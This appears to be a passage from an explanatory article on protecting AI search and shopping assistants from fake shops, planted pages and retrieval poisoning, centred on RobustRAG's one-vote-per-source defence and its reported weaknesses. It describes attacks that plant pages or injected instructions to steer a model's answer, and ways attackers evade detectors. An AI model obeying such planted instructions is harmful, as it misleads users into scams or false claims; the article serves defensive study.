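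An assistant could remove dead addresses by checking that each link works before showing it. In Podqi's sample, this would have removed about half of the risky domains without judging whether any seller was honest. Fake shops are harder to recognise. A list of each brand's official sites would expose impostors, but would not show whether an independent retailer is genuine. A recently registered domain is a warning sign, but every honest new shop has one too.

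If a platform waits for complaints, users can be harmed before it acts. TechSpot describes cloned shops of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm that appeared in ChatGPT's results, took payment details and delivered nothing. According to Infobae, OpenAI said it had removed the Russell & Bromley clones from its search index, but shoppers could have found them before that.

Firm requirements, such as a price limit, are easier to check because ordinary software can compare the finished answer with the catalogue. This would catch some of the unsuitable products in Wen and colleagues' tests, but not a product whose seller entered false details in the catalogue.

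### Claims and their sources

An assistant can also check whether the page it cites supports its claim. Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools on news articles, checking whether each tool identified the right article, publisher and web address. According to techbetter's summary of the test, *AI search engines are mostly wrong*, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The test used older versions of the tools, so current rates may differ.

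Comparing an answer with its source can catch a claim that the model invented or attributed to the wrong page. It does much less against a planted page, because the page contains the claim. An assistant that named Germain as the hot-dog champion could cite his website accurately. An attacker also has an incentive to state the false claim clearly, which makes the answer easy to match to the page.

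The assistant needs evidence from another source to reject the claim. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl in which AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs. A search of a business register might have exposed the company as fictional, though a fraudster can register a fake company.

### One vote per source

An assistant normally gives all its sources to the language model together, so a planted page can affect how the model treats the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, avoid this by answering from each source separately. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a language model retrieved text to answer from. Their method, RobustRAG, can work like this:

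1. The model answers the question once for each page, without seeing the other pages. It can also reply that the page contains no answer.
2. The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword no more than once per answer.
3. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without the pages.

For multiple-choice questions, a simple vote is enough. The winner cannot change if its lead among the honest pages is larger than the number of planted pages.

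Suppose an assistant reads five pages about whether kettle A or kettle B is quieter. The honest pages, in order of search rank, favour A, A, B, A and A. Each planted page pushes the lowest-ranked honest page off the list.

| Planted pages | Votes from honest pages | Votes if all planted pages choose B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A 4, B 1 | – | A |
| 1 | A 3, B 1 | A 3, B 2 | A |
| 2 | A 2, B 1 | A 2, B 3 | B |
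| 3 | A 2, B 0 | A 2, B 3 | B |

With one planted page, A still wins because its lead of two votes is large enough, whatever the page contains. Even an instruction to ignore every other source can change only that page's vote. Two planted pages are enough for the attacker to win here because one honest page already supports B. With three, the attacker controls most of the sources and wins even though the remaining honest pages all support A.

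Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages found through Google, one of them planted. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, an injected instruction made an undefended Llama-2 model give the attacker's answer 97% of the time. RobustRAG's keyword counting reduced this to 12%. With a Mistral model and no attack, RobustRAG answered 71% of these questions correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would be right whatever the planted passage contained.

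That guarantee fell to zero when five of the ten passages were planted. The method also took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Grouping pages can improve answers when there is no attack, but it leaves fewer votes and weakens the guarantee.

### When the vote fails

The number of useful pages matters more than the number retrieved. In the short-answer tests, a keyword normally had to appear in at least two of ten answers, but one appearance was enough if five or fewer pages offered an answer. A planted claim could then reach the final step alongside the honest one. This may help explain why, in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), a single planted document succeeded against a RobustRAG-style defence for 43%, 39% and 20% of the targets in three sets of questions. That test did not measure how the defence affected honest answers.

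Attackers can also add more pages. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested attacks that planted passages at a two-to-one ratio and made them less alike to avoid detection. These attacks succeeded 76% of the time against RobustRAG. The paper's own defence, RAGDefender, reduced the success rate to as little as 5% by checking for suspicious relationships between passages. A detector like this can help when counting fails, but this result comes from its developers.

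*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to sources that a search engine ranks highly or rates as reliable, and offers provable guarantees. The weighting would help if planted pages usually ranked low. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. Counting one vote per website owner would stop a seller from gaining votes by publishing more pages on one site. However, the three agreeing pages that worked so well in the SearchGEO tests appeared to come from separate sources.

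RobustRAG's tests used factual questions and short biographies. Recommendations are harder to settle by vote because honest reviewers disagree. If nine honest reviews give one kettle three votes, another two, and four others one each, a single planted review could produce a tie. Voting can also suppress important information. If nine pages praise a kettle and one reports that its maker has recalled it, the vote drops the recall because too few answers mention it.

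### A harmless product in the wrong place

A safety filter gives the same result for an ordinary kettle whether genuine or fake ratings put it third on a recommendation list. Making the filter strict enough to remove the kettle doesn't help, because the filter would then also remove it from lists where genuine ratings had put it.

The kettle can pass the other checks too, because the shop may be real, the price within the limit and the cited page accurate about the kettle's features. Only a comparison with the ranking that honest inputs would have produced would reveal the problem. Source-by-source voting makes some of this comparison possible for web pages, but not for a recommender trained on ratings.

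More checks don't necessarily add independent protection. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that layers which all judge the same retrieved pages together can fail for the same reason. It describes RobustRAG's use of separate answers as a more principled approach.

There is little direct evidence on how well output checks work against deliberate manipulation. The YouTube and TikTok studies had no attacker trying to get past the classifier, and Podqi did not compare the same assistant with and without a domain check. *TriShieldRAG* notes that the developers of two detectors of planted passages did not test them against attackers who adapt to the property each detector measures. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for retrieval-based systems, says it may not fully cover web search and recommenders. Researchers have tested RobustRAG and its successors against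 deliberate attacks, but mainly on questions with a known correct answer, and requests for product recommendations, such as the best kettle, seldom have one.
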